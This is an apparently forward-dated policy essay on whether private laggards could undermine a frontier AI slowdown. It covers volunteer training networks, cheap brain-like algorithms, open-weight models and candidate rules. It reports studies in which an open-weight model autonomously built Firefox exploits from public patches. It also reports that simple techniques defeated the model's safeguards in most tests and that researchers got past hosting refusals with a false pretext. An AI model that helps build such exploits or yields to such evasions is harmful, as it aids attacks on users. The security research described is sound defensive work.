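Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, performed 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. In 100 days, that would amount to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly GPT-4's training compute. Dividing by the sixfold penalty for 10,000 nodes leaves about 3.5 × 10²⁴, close to Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1. A volunteer effort as popular as Folding@home could therefore produce something like R1, which was near the frontier in January 2025, but only if the software worked at that scale and somebody ran the research.

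The other is Bitcoin, whose participants own about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI chips would buy a site of about a gigawatt, enough for 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Bitcoin grew that large because it paid people, and there is no obvious way to pay people to train an openly published model. Folding@home is a better guide to how much computing people will contribute without pay, though it peaked in the first months of the Covid pandemic, when its cause was unusually popular.

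Epoch AI concludes that these networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but won't catch up with the frontier this decade. That seems right if the leading developers don't pause. If they pause for three years or more, a network might catch up if it grew more like Bitcoin than like Folding@home, but there is little evidence that one would.

Companies can use the same methods to link their own data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from community training because the two have different consequences for governments. If a company splits a run between a dozen large data centres, governments can still inspect them. A run spread over thousands of homes has no such site to inspect, but governments could learn about it because its organisers have to advertise to recruit strangers.

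### A breakthrough that needs little compute

All the reasons for reassurance so far depend on the number of chips needed. A rich person can't easily hide 145,000 chips, and volunteers can't easily assemble them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks the most dangerous AI won't need nearly that many. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm for superintelligence, and that somebody will eventually find a much better kind.

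His main evidence is the human brain. He describes the cortex as a fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts out random and repeats the same basic unit about 100 million times. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and it changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet it enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets without being redesigned for each task. Nobody knows how it works, so at least one powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

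Byrnes then makes three guesses about what would follow. Training a human-level AI from scratch would take something like one consumer gaming card, or in practice perhaps ten H100 chips. Going from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two years of calendar time. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of people and organisations worldwide could use it.

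Byrnes puts the compute at a thousandth or less of what developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²², slightly less than Pluralis's volunteers have already used. Ten modern chips would do that much computation in about two months. Byrnes calls such hardware "very inexpensive, widely available, and all-but-impossible to track or govern".

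One objection is that with so much money at stake, somebody would have found such an algorithm already. Byrnes replies that simple ideas sometimes go unnoticed for years, as wheels on suitcases did. He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which had resisted mathematicians despite a million-dollar prize. The hypothesis was proved with the help of AI in November 2026, but it still supports his point that a problem can stay open for a very long time and then be solved. Byrnes also expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, comparable to a search engine, and that now looks like an underestimate. If they can help settle famous problems in mathematics, they might also help find a better learning algorithm, perhaps sooner than he expected.

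The brain is good evidence that such an algorithm exists and weaker evidence about the rest. It shows that a general intelligence can run on few resources, but evolution took a very long time to produce one. Byrnes acknowledges that his gaming-card figure rests on his opinions about which of the brain's computations matter, and nobody has built a small system to test it.

### The case from the record of scaling

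So far, AI has advanced mostly by using more compute, and Gundlach and colleagues found that some of its best ideas save more compute in larger runs. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's gain in pretraining efficiency to such ideas. If AI generally improves this way, a group with ten chips will keep missing most of the improvement.

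Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the finding as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress won't work without limits on compute. Limits on compute would therefore also limit algorithmic progress to some extent, which is encouraging for a government that can control chips.

Byrnes responds to this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He questions the usual figures for algorithmic progress and argues that the long series of efficiency gains reflects how heavily language models depend on data and compute, a dependence that a brain-like algorithm would not share. His reply is coherent, but it means that no evidence from language models could count against his view, so outsiders have very little to test it with.

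The commenter who responded in most detail to Byrnes's post accepts that a new kind of algorithm might appear but disputes that it would appear in a basement. Early versions would be inefficient, perhaps a thousand times worse than the brain, and developers would probably combine them with language models, so they would first become useful on a very large cluster. The commenter expects someone with such a cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

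The commenter also estimates, from the game-playing program AlphaZero, that going from a skilled human level to far above the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. Byrnes's ten chips for two months would then become 300 to 3,000 chips for two months, or ten chips for 5 to 50 years. A billionaire or a mid-sized company could afford the larger number of chips, but a few friends could not. The calculation assumes that a brain-like algorithm would scale as AlphaZero did, which is uncertain.

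The history of scaling seems the better guide to the next few years, because every leading model so far has come from scaling. But a slowdown would shorten the commenter's warning period. The companies with the largest clusters are the most likely to notice an inefficient early version, and they would have agreed to hold back. Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer might then find one first.

### Why low costs would change the problem

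If Byrnes is right, almost anyone could afford a frontier run, so counting the developers who can afford one is not reassuring. If 20,000 capable groups each had a one in ten thousand chance of going ahead, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so is 86%. The lag between leaders and followers would also stop mattering, because the winning group might never have published a model that anyone could test.

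Governments would also lose their easiest means of control. They can find a gigawatt campus, but Byrnes thinks knowing where all the giant data centres are would help only marginally. He thinks regulation of people who experiment with small models and post papers online is so unlikely that it is hardly worth discussing.

But the danger depends on how long the slowdown lasts. In 2025 Byrnes guessed that the new kind of AI was probably 5 to 25 years away, and he doubted it would come sooner. If so, a slowdown of six weeks or two years beginning now would probably end before the breakthrough, but a ban meant to last decades would face a much more serious problem. Ordinary progress might have a similar effect by then. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling 3× to 10× a year, matching Grok 4 would take only 2 × 10²² FLOP in four to nine years. Gundlach and colleagues found that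 efficiency gains depend on scale, which is a reason to expect this to take longer.

A slowdown might even make the breakthrough happen sooner. A limit on large training runs would give researchers a new reason to look for methods that don't need them, and some of the people whose projects had stopped would have time to look. Byrnes already complains that researchers trying to replace language models present their work as a safer alternative, and that campaigns against language models help them do this.

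## What can people do with weights that are already public?

People who can't afford to train a near-frontier model can download one. Z.ai's Hugging Face model card for GLM-5.3 includes the few lines of code needed to load the model. Z.ai also published a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 160 gigabytes, the combined memory of five high-end gaming graphics cards.

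A slowdown would not affect the copies that people already have. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that anyone can copy and share public weights indefinitely, and that licences are hard to enforce. For example, people allegedly used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

Published weights create two separate dangers. People can misuse abilities the model already has, for example to break into computers, and a private developer that is behind the frontier can start from the weights and build something beyond it. A criminal gang with GLM-5.3 could do a lot of damage without bringing a more dangerous model closer. Only a developer that passes the leaders undermines a slowdown in the sense of changing who builds the next dangerous model.

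### Improving a model without pretraining a new one

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a fairly small set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as drafting contracts. It can be very cheap, as when DeepSeek trained Alibaba's published Qwen models to reason. Reinforcement learning costs more, partly because somebody has to build the practice environments and graders.

Two other methods don't change the weights. A developer can give the model better software tools for running programs, keeping notes, checking its results or dividing a job among several copies. A user can also apply more compute to each task by letting the model work longer or make more attempts.

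GLM-5.3 is a good measure of how much post-training can improve a model. Z.ai built it on the same pretrained base as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and attributed all the improvement to post-training. The company used tens of times as many long practice tasks, made them more varied and trained for much longer (杨 (2026), *智谱发布 GLM-5.3*).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (command-line work) | 4.6 | 28.3 |
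| DeepSWE v1.1 (long software projects) | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional work with several tools) | 23.8 | 28.5 |

These are Z.ai's own figures, but outside tests also show a large improvement. On FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software engineering, GLM-5.3 ranks second and GLM-5.2 fifth, according to KrASIA. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws (日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026)).

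The gains were uneven, with one test score rising sixfold and another by only a fifth. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was also made by further post-training, showed similarly uneven gains. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, which may be why command-line work improved most.

GLM-5.3 still trailed the best closed models on most tests. Claude Fable 5 beat it on FrontierSWE. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model, but behind the leading models.

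Z.ai claims that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos 5 at reviewing source code for flaws. If so, post-training alone can bring an older base model up to the frontier on a narrow skill. But noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cautions that some of the security benchmarks measure something other than finding a vulnerability. In the paper behind one of them, people checked 759 crashes and confirmed only 9 new flaws.

Giving a model more compute when it runs also helps, but it helps a stronger model at least as much. Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3 completed 105 security tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 in two hours and 247 in six. Tripling the time raised GLM-5.3's total by 24% and Mythos 5's by 36%, so the gap between them grew from 76 tasks to 117.

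Better tools can improve results substantially without any training. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months (CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*). Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits both better models and better techniques for steering them, running them at scale and filtering out false alarms, but doesn't separate their effects. Users of open models can adopt the same techniques, and GLM-5.3 achieved its FrontierSWE ranking while running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software.

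With these methods, Z.ai stayed roughly half a year behind the frontier in cyber skills as the frontier advanced. If the frontier had paused, the same methods would have brought Z.ai closer to it. Z.ai thinks it may be far from the limit of what its base model can do, but nobody outside the company can check that, and Z.ai wants customers to believe it.

Z.ai also had its original training data, its practice environments and the staff who built the model, all of which a small group that downloads the weights would lack. DeepSeek's work on Qwen shows that one developer can greatly improve another's model, but DeepSeek is a serious lab and was copying abilities from a stronger model of its own. The companies best able to use published weights to advance the frontier therefore seem to be those that were already close to it, though a much smaller group can misuse them.

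### The Firefox experiment

Mozilla publishes the source code of its security fixes before it ships them to users. Until a fix ships, anyone can read it and try to work out the flaw in the version people are still running. Security engineers call this interval the patch gap. Mozilla describes the changes as routine improvements and leaves out details of the flaw, so exploiting the gap used to take rare expertise and a lot of time.

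In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether an open-weight model could turn such fixes into exploits by itself. The Epoch AI researchers gave GLM-5.3 a Firefox release, basic tools and only the information that was public on the release day, and told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users. The model then worked without help and chose which flaws to pursue (KIberblick, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, 2026). It was meant to build a web page that could steal a file from the computer of anyone who visited it.

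GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack used about $1,000 of compute. The model had up to 48 hours for each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

The $1,000 leaves out most of the project's cost. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, so the six successful attacks account for about 6% of the total. The total is a lot of money for a teenager but not for an organised criminal group, which could reuse the preparation against later versions of Firefox.

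Ament and colleagues spent about $100,000 more trying to attack Google Chrome, but failed. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions needed a second flaw that nobody had published. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the next release on October 27, so later attacks should be harder. But needing this flaw also makes the result more impressive, because reading the published fixes was not enough.

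What was new was who could do this. In June, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview turned 18 recent Firefox patches into eight working exploits. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. The general public could not use Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had to switch off the safeguards on its public models before testing whether they could build exploits too. By October, anyone could attempt it with a model that no company could take away. (The success rates aren't comparable, because Anthropic counted individual patches and Epoch counted Firefox versions, each of which offered several fixes to choose from.)

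An exploit is also only one part of a crime. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the attacker still has to get Firefox users to visit the malicious page. Ament and colleagues don't say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

They do recommend that software makers keep fixes private until the fixes are ready to ship, and then ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week. If an exploit takes one or two days to build, a weekly schedule could still leave an attacker five days or more to use it.

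This experiment is evidence about misuse, not about the race to the frontier. GLM-5.3 was already months behind the best closed models at the time, and the result would have been the same if every leading lab had stopped training in September.

### The dispute over open release

One argument against publishing strong models is that nobody can undo the release. If a company discovers that its closed model is dangerous, it can change the model, block users or switch it off. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei added that developers can hardly monitor what people do with open models.

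Safeguards are also much weaker in a model that anyone can modify. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai also held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the screening and monitoring, and fine-tuning can undo the training.

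Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for the company that makes Claude, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer. Still, Ament and colleagues met no refusals from any company hosting GLM-5.3, including Z.ai. They had falsely described their work as a security exercise, but a criminal could do the same.

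Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which people weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for harmless purposes, and standard tests sometimes did not detect the change.

Open models cost nothing beyond the compute to run them, and a hospital or law firm can use one without sending its records to another company. Even Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Lambert and Xu (2026) argue in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that technology built and shared in public is safe and secure and helps the economy grow.

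Part of that argument comes from open-source software, where strangers can read the code and spot mistakes. It applies only partly to AI models, because nobody can read billions of weights like a program, and developers often keep the training data and code private. But outsiders can test a downloaded model as much as they like without the developer's permission. In September, for example, CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber skills, as Fasano and colleagues note.

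Supporters also say that open models help people defend their systems. Z.ai argues that advanced security tools should be available to small teams and developers of free software, not only to customers that a few closed labs select. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, adds that defenders outnumber attackers, own more chips and control the systems under attack. They can also check their software for flaws before releasing it. For several years, attackers have had AI that can write convincing scam messages, but it has not completely changed how they operate.

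In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worries that criminals could run teams of hacking agents on private machines, where no company is watching. Attackers can also remove a model's safety training and fine-tune it for hacking, which might make it more useful to them than a stronger closed model. But Saxe concludes that attackers already have these tools, so restrictions would mostly take them away from defenders.

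Open weights also spread power more widely. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes how the White House imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos in June 2026, covering all foreign nationals. Anthropic found the rule so complicated to comply with that it withdrew both products entirely, so even customers who had done nothing wrong lost access. Nobody could take GLM-5.3 away from someone who had already downloaded it, so the permanence that worries critics is also a reason to want open models.

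Both sides have money at stake. Z.ai benefits from praising openness, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports the accusation that Anthropic exaggerates the danger to protect itself from cheaper rivals. The article also points out that Amodei has given similar warnings about Anthropic's own models, and that those warnings contributed to a US ban.

Events in the autumn of 2026 partly tested these views. Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April, because there was little public sign of disaster more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". By the end of October, Lambert largely stood by the prediction but was nervous about it, and he conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word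 for an expensive and difficult period.

Both the disclosures and the strain on emergency security teams are ambiguous evidence. Defenders are often the first to find the flaws that get disclosed, and Lambert doesn't trace the attacks to open models. The record so far looks more like a costly acceleration of familiar crime than a collapse. But as Özcan and colleagues argue, the fact that earlier models didn't cause a catastrophe is not evidence that a more capable one would be safe.

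That caution seems most justified in biology. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while building defences would take years. A software company can fix a bug in days and send the fix to every user, but there is no equivalent for a new virus. He wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release, when a decision to withhold them can still make a difference.

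### Would slowing the frontier help defenders?

A slowdown could help defenders by leaving less for open-weight developers to copy into models that attackers can use. This applies at least where those developers still learn from the leaders' models, as Anthropic alleges Z.ai did for GLM-5.3.

A slowdown could also deprive defenders of their head start. UK AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for organisations with access to the best closed systems to prepare. Anthropic's Project Glasswing used that time by giving selected defenders access to Mythos Preview before similarly capable open models appeared. Fasano and colleagues report that the project found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If the leading developers had paused before training Mythos Preview, many of those flaws would still be there when the first open model capable of finding them was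 released.

A head start over attackers helps defenders more when fixes reach users quickly. Browsers update every week, so defenders can ship many fixes during six months with a better model than the attackers have. Many factory controllers, medical devices and home routers go years without an update, if they ever get one. Their owners can't do much with a six-month lead, and would gain more from slower frontier AI development that delayed the attackers' next model.

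The Firefox experiment also shows a drawback of finding more bugs. Each published fix gives attackers a hint about how to attack users who haven't received it yet, so a defender that finds bugs fourteen times as fast also publishes hints fourteen times as fast. Unless updates reach users faster too, stronger defensive models could make some users less safe for a while.

The leaders can avoid part of this conflict because they can slow development without withholding the models they already have. Anthropic could delay its next training run and still lend its best existing model to hospitals, browser makers and power companies. Defenders would lose little in a short slowdown, but in a long one open models would eventually catch up with that model, and defenders would no longer have better AI than attackers. Defenders would still have the fixes they had made by then, and attackers would have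 to look for flaws that an equally strong model had missed.

Slowing frontier AI development looks more clearly helpful in biology. Governments need years to improve disease surveillance, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines, and having the newest model for a few extra months would not remove most of that work. But the delay protects them only as long as no trailing developer reaches the dangerous capability independently and publishes the model.

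## Which rules would bind private laggards?

The fourth premise of the undermining argument is that no available rule would stop a private laggard. Whether this is true depends on who makes the rule. The table lists rules ranging from one company's promise, which binds only that company, to an agreement among governments, which could in principle cover everyone.

| Rule | Rival domestic companies | Companies abroad | Wealthy individual | Volunteers and small groups |
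|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's promise | No | No | No | No |
| Industry agreement | Only those that join | Only those that join | Unlikely | No |
| National law | Yes, unless exempt | Only their business in that country | Yes, while the project stays there | On paper |
| Export controls on chips and cloud services | No | Partly | Only if the project is abroad | Hardly |
| International agreement | Yes | Yes, if their governments take part | Yes | On paper, and partly in practice |

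### A company's promise

A company can drop a promise whenever it wants. Anthropic calls its own slowdown measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

Amodei thinks a promise can spread to other companies anyway. He asks new Anthropic hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He writes that after a few such messages, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some candidates praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in, which could mislead the other companies about how much it matters to recruits.

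Even if the pressure is real, it works only on companies that recruit from the same pool of job candidates. It might affect Meta and xAI, but probably not DeepSeek, and it wouldn't affect a volunteer network, which doesn't hire.

### An agreement among the labs

American antitrust law lets any company slow down alone, but if rivals agree to compete less, a court may treat their agreement as a cartel. On September 18, six days after Amodei's first pacing essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs argue the companies made an illegal deal largely in public, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay on the day it appeared. The plaintiffs say slower progress makes their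 subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress for regulation.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations. Altman replied that the labs could start work without one. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse.

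Antitrust specialists are less hostile to cooperation, but few want an exemption either. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a group of them considered how the law should treat rival AI firms that agree to slow the rollout of new capabilities. Most thought existing law could handle genuine safety cooperation but wanted guidance from the enforcement agencies. One doubted that agencies could legally weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding.

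Several of the specialists suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. Such a letter would reassure the labs about the government, but it wouldn't stop subscribers from suing.

The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to work together to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). Their encouragement does not protect the labs from a federal suit.

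Even a lawful agreement would cover only the companies that joined it, and a company that hopes to overtake the leaders has the least reason to join. Wider membership would make the agreement more useful but also harder to defend in court. If every strong developer joined, customers would have no faster rival to switch to, which is the harm antitrust law exists to prevent.

### National law and the bills in Congress

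A national law avoids the antitrust problem because companies can obey the same legal limit without making an agreement with one another. It also covers rivals that would never have joined voluntarily.

Congress has passed no law that would bind private laggards. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By December 4 there were three serious bills on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

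| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can block dangerous models | Developers need approval first | Commerce Secretary can block dangerous models |
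| Limit on pace | None | None | Regulator can require limits on capability growth |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with pacing. It would let CAISI make companies set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources that go into development. It is also the only one with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. The sponsors published an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and the text is still a discussion draft. If it passed, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt development, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. A developer now six months behind the frontier could reach today's level well before then.

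Meanwhile the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report.

A law of this kind could bind Meta, xAI, or a billionaire's project in Texas. It couldn't make Moonshot stop training in Beijing, though it could restrict what Moonshot sells to Americans. The SAFE AI Act would extend legal liability to harm that a developer's models cause without being told to. Liability gives a wealthy company a strong reason to be careful, but it may do little to deter a volunteer network with no assets worth suing for.

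Lawmakers also have to decide how large a developer must be before the law applies. The original July version of the FRONTIER Act set duties that varied with a developer's size. One of its sponsors, Rep. Scott Franklin, said it focused on only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Revenue is an easy way to measure a company's size, but it is a poor guide to how capable its models are. Amodei points out that California's SB 53, a transparency law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Moonshot's subscription income was running at $300 million a year in June, so an American company with the same income and models as good as Kimi K3 might have been exempt from the law's main duties. Safe Superintelligence or a billionaire's private project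 might go years without any revenue.

### Compute thresholds

Training compute is a better measure for many purposes. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute or hardware above which a rule applies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists several advantages: developers can estimate a run's compute before they start, regulators can verify it afterwards, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies. It recommends using a threshold to decide which models to inspect more closely, not as a measure of danger.

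The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

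Which compute counts towards the total matters a great deal for followers. The EU counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation as well as pretraining. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new one only if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A small group that improved a downloaded model would have stayed far below that. Yet some improvements after pretraining are worth as much as multiplying training compute by five, and a few are worth more than multiplying it by twenty.

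A fixed threshold also weakens as training gets more efficient. If a capability takes *C* FLOP at the start, the threshold is *T*, and the compute required falls *a*-fold each year, the capability drops below the threshold after

*t* = ln(*C* / *T*) / ln *a* years.

The next table applies this to a capability that initially takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. The slower rate of algorithmic progress is the traditional estimate, and the faster is Anson Ho's best guess with post-training included. The last two thresholds come from a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI.

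| Threshold | Where it comes from | Time at 3× a year | Time at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Biden's executive order | 18 months | 8 months |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | 3.6 years | 20 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI's ban on training | 5.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 10²² FLOP | MIRI's monitoring rule | 9.8 years | 4.7 years |

Some near-frontier models have already fallen below these compute thresholds. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than half of the EU's threshold, and Kimi K3's pretraining may have taken about 10²⁵.

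At the same time, cheaper chips and bigger budgets push more developers over a fixed compute threshold. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, raised this objection to a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and *Politico* published in October. The bill treated models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models, and Sacks warned that it would eventually cover "most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028, which lends his warning some support.

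Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic then said it would revise the bill.

The European Commission can already raise or lower the EU's threshold, and Anthony Aguirre proposes in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that an international agency lower its threshold when algorithms improve. But raising a threshold to spare start-ups exempts more of the dangerous models, and lowering it to keep up with algorithms covers more small developers. Avoiding both problems requires measuring capability directly, which a regulator can do only after somebody has trained the model.

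### Waiting periods

Amodei's proposed law would apply a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait to every frontier lab. For 60 to 90 days after training a significantly stronger model, a lab could use only older models to make its future ones more capable. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic's version lets its staff use the new model for safety and security work from the first day.

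Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait, because his modelling suggests that 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by only about two months. In August the AI Futures Project, where he works, had suggested letting companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The group said one advantage was that the public would probably get each new model before the lab's own researchers could use it on AI research.

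If a lab released its new model during the wait, exempt followers such as Meta or Moonshot could gain that advantage by renting the model and using it for research while the lab itself was still waiting. A regulator could prevent this in the United States by applying the wait to customers too, but someone would then have to check what customers were doing. Anthropic's pause in general releases avoids the problem for now.

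### A cap on research compute

A different way to slow a lab is to limit the computing power it spends on making models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also of the AI Futures Project, propose a research compute cap of about 15% of a company's total. To make it enforceable, they propose a procedure called Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip and the hours it ran.
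2. It converts the different chips into one unit, such as the equivalent of an H100.
3. Staff and AI classifiers sort the jobs into those that help make models more capable and those that don't.
4. The company publishes the totals, including chips that stood idle, and an independent auditor checks them.

In Larsen and Dean's worked example, a lab spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. Under a stricter allocation, it spends 19% on capabilities research and 51% on serving customers. Customers' conversations count as capabilities work if the company later trains on them. Larsen and Dean admit that many jobs will be hard to classify.

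The AI Futures Project's earlier proposal would require companies to spend perhaps 25% of their compute on safety research and to publish nearly all of it. This would discourage companies from disguising capabilities work as safety research, because they would have to share that work with competitors. But any useful capabilities discovery they published would also go directly to the followers, including those abroad.

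Whether a research cap lets an exempt follower overtake the leader depends on how much compute the follower has. Suppose a leading lab has ten units of compute and a follower has one, and both would normally use 64% for capabilities research, or 6.4 and 0.64 units. Capping the leader alone at 15% reduces its research compute to 1.5 units, still more than twice the follower's. But a follower with over 23% of the leader's total compute (15 ÷ 64) would then use more for research than the leader. On this calculation, the cap could safely exempt Z.ai, but not a company with as much compute as xAI.

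A cap set as a share would also be unusually hard on a private project with no customers. The project would have to use the other 85% of its chips for something like safety research, rent them out or leave them idle. That might be an advantage, because a project that releases nothing is the hardest for outsiders to watch.

### Should followers be exempt?

Anthropic would exempt private laggards. In an exchange with the investor Gavin Baker on X, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would slow the very best models while "not constraining those who are catching up". He said this would hurt the leading labs' business interests and help challengers, including those that publish their weights. Parekh notes that Amodei's November principles also apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

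By contrast, some critics say a slowdown could consolidate the frontier labs' power just as many others are trying to catch up, according to *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, an NPR report (Allyn 2026). A freeze that covered everyone would tend to do this, because the leaders would keep the best models, the most customers and the most chips, and nobody could legally build anything better.

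Both accounts can be right, because they describe different rules. A slowdown that binds followers protects the leaders from competition. If followers are exempt, they catch up, and once one of them passes the leaders, the leaders' restraint no longer slows the frontier. Amodei's version exempts followers, which addresses the critics' complaint but strengthens the argument that private developers would undermine the slowdown.

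An exemption for followers undermines the slowdown less if it ends when a follower reaches the frontier. In the earlier example, where the leaders are eight months ahead and drop to half speed, a follower at full speed catches up after sixteen months. If the slowdown then applies to that follower too, the leaders will have lost their lead, but the frontier will keep advancing at half speed. Amodei's principles seem to allow for this, since they would apply to any company near the frontier, although lawmakers would have to define "near".

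This works only for followers subject to American law. Moonshot would have the same sixteen months to develop without restriction, and no American rule would apply to it afterward.

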